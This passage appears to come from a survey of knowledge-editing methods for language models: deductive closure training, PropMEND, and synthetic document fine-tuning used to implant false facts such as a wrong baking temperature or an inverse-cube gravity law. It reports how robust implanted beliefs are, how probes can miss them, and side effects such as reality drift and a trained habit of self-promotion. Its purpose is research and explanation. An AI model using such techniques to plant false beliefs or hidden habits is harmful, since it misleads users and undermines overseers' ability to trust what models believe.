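An earlier method needs no stored rules. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) use the model itself to approximate the deductive closure of a set of statements, which is everything that follows from them. They prompt the model to write statements that follow from a given statement and others that contradict it, then fine-tune the model on a consistent selection. They reason that models judge the relations between statements better than they recall facts. For example, a model that cannot say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died may still work it out when the prompt gives the years of his birth and death.

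The method can start from a statement that may be false. Suppose a model writes that Meiji was the last Japanese emperor and assigns this a 60% probability of being true. It assigns 20% to an implication of that statement, that Japan has had no emperor since, and 90% to a contradiction of it, that Meiji's son became emperor. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, which has a score of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first is false, the second can be false and the third true, which has a score of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second score is higher, so the method rejects the first statement. For an edit, the researchers instead fix the new fact as true and discard whatever conflicts with it.

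A variant prompts the model to combine the new fact with related facts from its earlier training. After an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, for example, the model could use the fact that he is married to Akshata Murthy to write that she is the prime minister's wife. With ten edits to Llama 2 7B, this variant answered 41.7% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions, compared with 20.0% for plain implications, 11.1% for MEMIT and 0.7% for fine-tuning on the edits alone. Each edit had only three questions, so these figures are imprecise. With 1,000 edits, the best version scored 15.4%, compared with 4.1% for fine-tuning and 0.6% for MEMIT.

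The model also misses some simple consequences. A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" usually cannot name Karen Lawrence's child. Deductive closure training raised accuracy on such reversed questions from 2.2% to 48.3%. For statements that link a person to a description, such as being Germany's ninth chancellor, accuracy rose only from 3.7% to 10.7% in one direction and from 3.0% to 15.7% in the other. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that generating more statements might help. They followed only one layer of implications and warn that the method may reinforce the model's existing errors.

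### Learning how an edit should spread

*PropMEND* avoids writing a list for each new edit. Like MEND, it trains auxiliary networks to transform gradients, but it replaces the paraphrases in MEND's training with questions about consequences, such as the birth year of the British prime minister after an edit that gives Keir Starmer the office. Training adjusts these networks so that the transformed gradients make correct answers more likely. The trained networks need only the text of a new fact.

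The researchers trained PropMEND on 3,686 edits from RippleEdits and tested it on 500 others, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy rose from 9.2% to 22.4% on questions about consequences whose answers do not appear in the edit. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave 22.4%. The next best weight-editing method, MEMIT, reached 12.7%.

The practice edits and the test edits share many relations, so this result does not show whether PropMEND learned a general ability. A second dataset tests this with edits that each describe an invented person or company and its connections to three real things. In one edit, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and later lived in China. The model must then name the currency of the country where he was born. The researchers chose real things and relations that language models know well, and kept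 some out of the practice edits. The table shows percentage accuracy with Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Test questions | No edit | Best earlier weight edit | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| things and relations both seen in practice | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| new things | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| new relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
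| both new | 9.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

The scaled-up version of PropMEND had about twenty times as many parameters in its auxiliary networks and trained on 30,000 practice edits instead of 4,000. It nearly solved the familiar questions but barely improved on questions where both the entities and the relations were new. The model could answer about half of those questions when the fact was in the prompt, so missing knowledge explains only part of the failure. PropMEND seems to learn mainly how edits should spread along particular relations, and less about how to draw consequences in general.

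The practice questions were still essential. When the researchers replaced them with paraphrases in a smaller version, accuracy on familiar questions fell from 56.7% to 10.6%. PropMEND has other limits. Its auxiliary networks are as large as the model they edit, the tests cover only one edit at a time, and the edited models tended to get worse at writing long answers.

### Documents from a world where the fact is true

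Synthetic document fine-tuning describes the changed world much more fully. A language model writes thousands of documents that might exist if the new fact were true, and researchers train the target model on them as if they were part of its original training text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, begin with a "universe context", a detailed account of a world in which the fact holds. A language model then suggests types of documents that might mention the fact, drafts them and revises them. In one case, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents that gave 450°F instead of 350°F as the right temperature for baking a cake.

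They implant false facts mainly for safety research, for instance to see how a model behaves when it believes it is in a different situation. They say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts.

The universe context can also specify what else changes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) gives the example of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law. The Earth's year might have a different length in that world, or something else might keep it the same, and the context can state which. The context therefore serves a similar purpose to *EVEDIT*'s event descriptions. Whoever writes or approves it chooses what else changes, and a language model fills in the details.

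### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts, from plausible news to a blatant error about gravity. They implanted each separately in Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts.

The first group of tests concerned consequences. For the false baking temperature, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompt usually led to answers that fit the false fact, except when the fact was among the most implausible. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even though the researchers had split the universe context into single-sentence edits that included many related claims. Evidently, adding consequences is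 not enough when each is stored as an isolated statement. Varied documents also generalised better than paraphrases of the context.

Some effects reached well beyond the original fact. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Because synthetic documents can also mention consequences, some correct answers in these tests may come from memory instead of inference. The smart-oven task is stronger evidence of inference, since writing code differs greatly from reading articles about cakes. In a related experiment, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The resulting shifts were weaker on questions further in meaning from the training data, but they still affected results on a test of gender bias.

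Slocum and colleagues then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This barely changed the answers of models trained on documents, but the prompted models often went back to the true answer. The result was similar after a four-turn debate with another model. Longer reasoning also made little difference in a test of six facts with Qwen3-32B, using up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

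The most implausible facts were less stable. Models trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they showed it descriptions of both laws. Training on the documents had apparently added the false law without removing the models' knowledge of the true one.

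Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained a simple classifier on the model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. They always tested the classifier on a fact it had not seen. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training and three of the five dated before it. A classifier can pick up unusual features of the synthetic text, so detecting a falsehood does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

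### What the documents change by accident

The documents can also make a model more likely to treat fictional things as real, which Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call reality drift. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, they trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to give it unusual habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance, up from 3%. The documents were not meant to change either answer.

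They reduced the drift by grafting, which means training a LoRA correction on an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained as an assistant, and adding that correction to the finished model. Grafting lowered the chances to 25% for Harry Potter and 18% for the Tyrell Corporation. In a separate test of five false facts, it avoided 73% of the drift for made-up names but implanted the facts slightly less strongly (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale). Placing a special tag before every document also reduced the drift but weakened the intended behaviour. Slocum and colleagues used such a tag, so their models may have drifted less.

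### In advance or on demand

Training on consequences means inferring them at the time of the edit. The model can then answer directly without combining facts, the step it failed at when asked about Clara's head of state. CaKE's practice questions have the same purpose, but they train the model to use a new fact instead of storing particular answers.

Stored consequences can go out of date. If an editor later withdraws the claim that Carol is Alice's father and names nobody else, nothing in ChainEdit's rule would remove Mary as Alice's mother. Doyle's system would have recorded the reason for concluding that Mary was the mother, so it could withdraw that conclusion too. A program that derives the mother only when someone asks avoids the problem because it starts from the current facts. Nobody has to decide how many consequences to list, either, but the program has to repeat the inference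 for each question and needs access to the relevant facts.

Putting the new fact in the prompt is the simplest way to derive consequences on demand, and it generalised far better than PropMEND to new things and relations. But in Slocum and colleagues' tests, models gave up the fact under pressure. Those facts were false, so abandoning them was often the right response. For a real transfer like Messi's, a developer would want the model to keep the fact when a user wrongly disputes it, but to give it up if good evidence showed that the transfer had fallen through.

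In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) combine the two approaches. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then put a fact from outside the training set in the tag and questioned the model. In one test, they used the claim that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, and asked how high Canada's capital was. No training document had worked out that consequence, so the model had to derive it when answering.

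The researchers counted an answer as a success only if it used the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. The 9% figure understates what the original model could infer, because the model often used the fact but mentioned the prompt. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that used the fact rose from 30% to 57%, and the share that did so without mentioning the prompt rose from 8% to 32%.

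The model came close to models trained separately on each fact when answering questions about causes and making rough estimates, except for events after its original training. It was less likely to keep the fact when a user disputed it. Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to train this way, because they may more easily detect that a fact in the tag conflicts with what they learned earlier. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, found some evidence that training on documents about a single fact works better in larger models.
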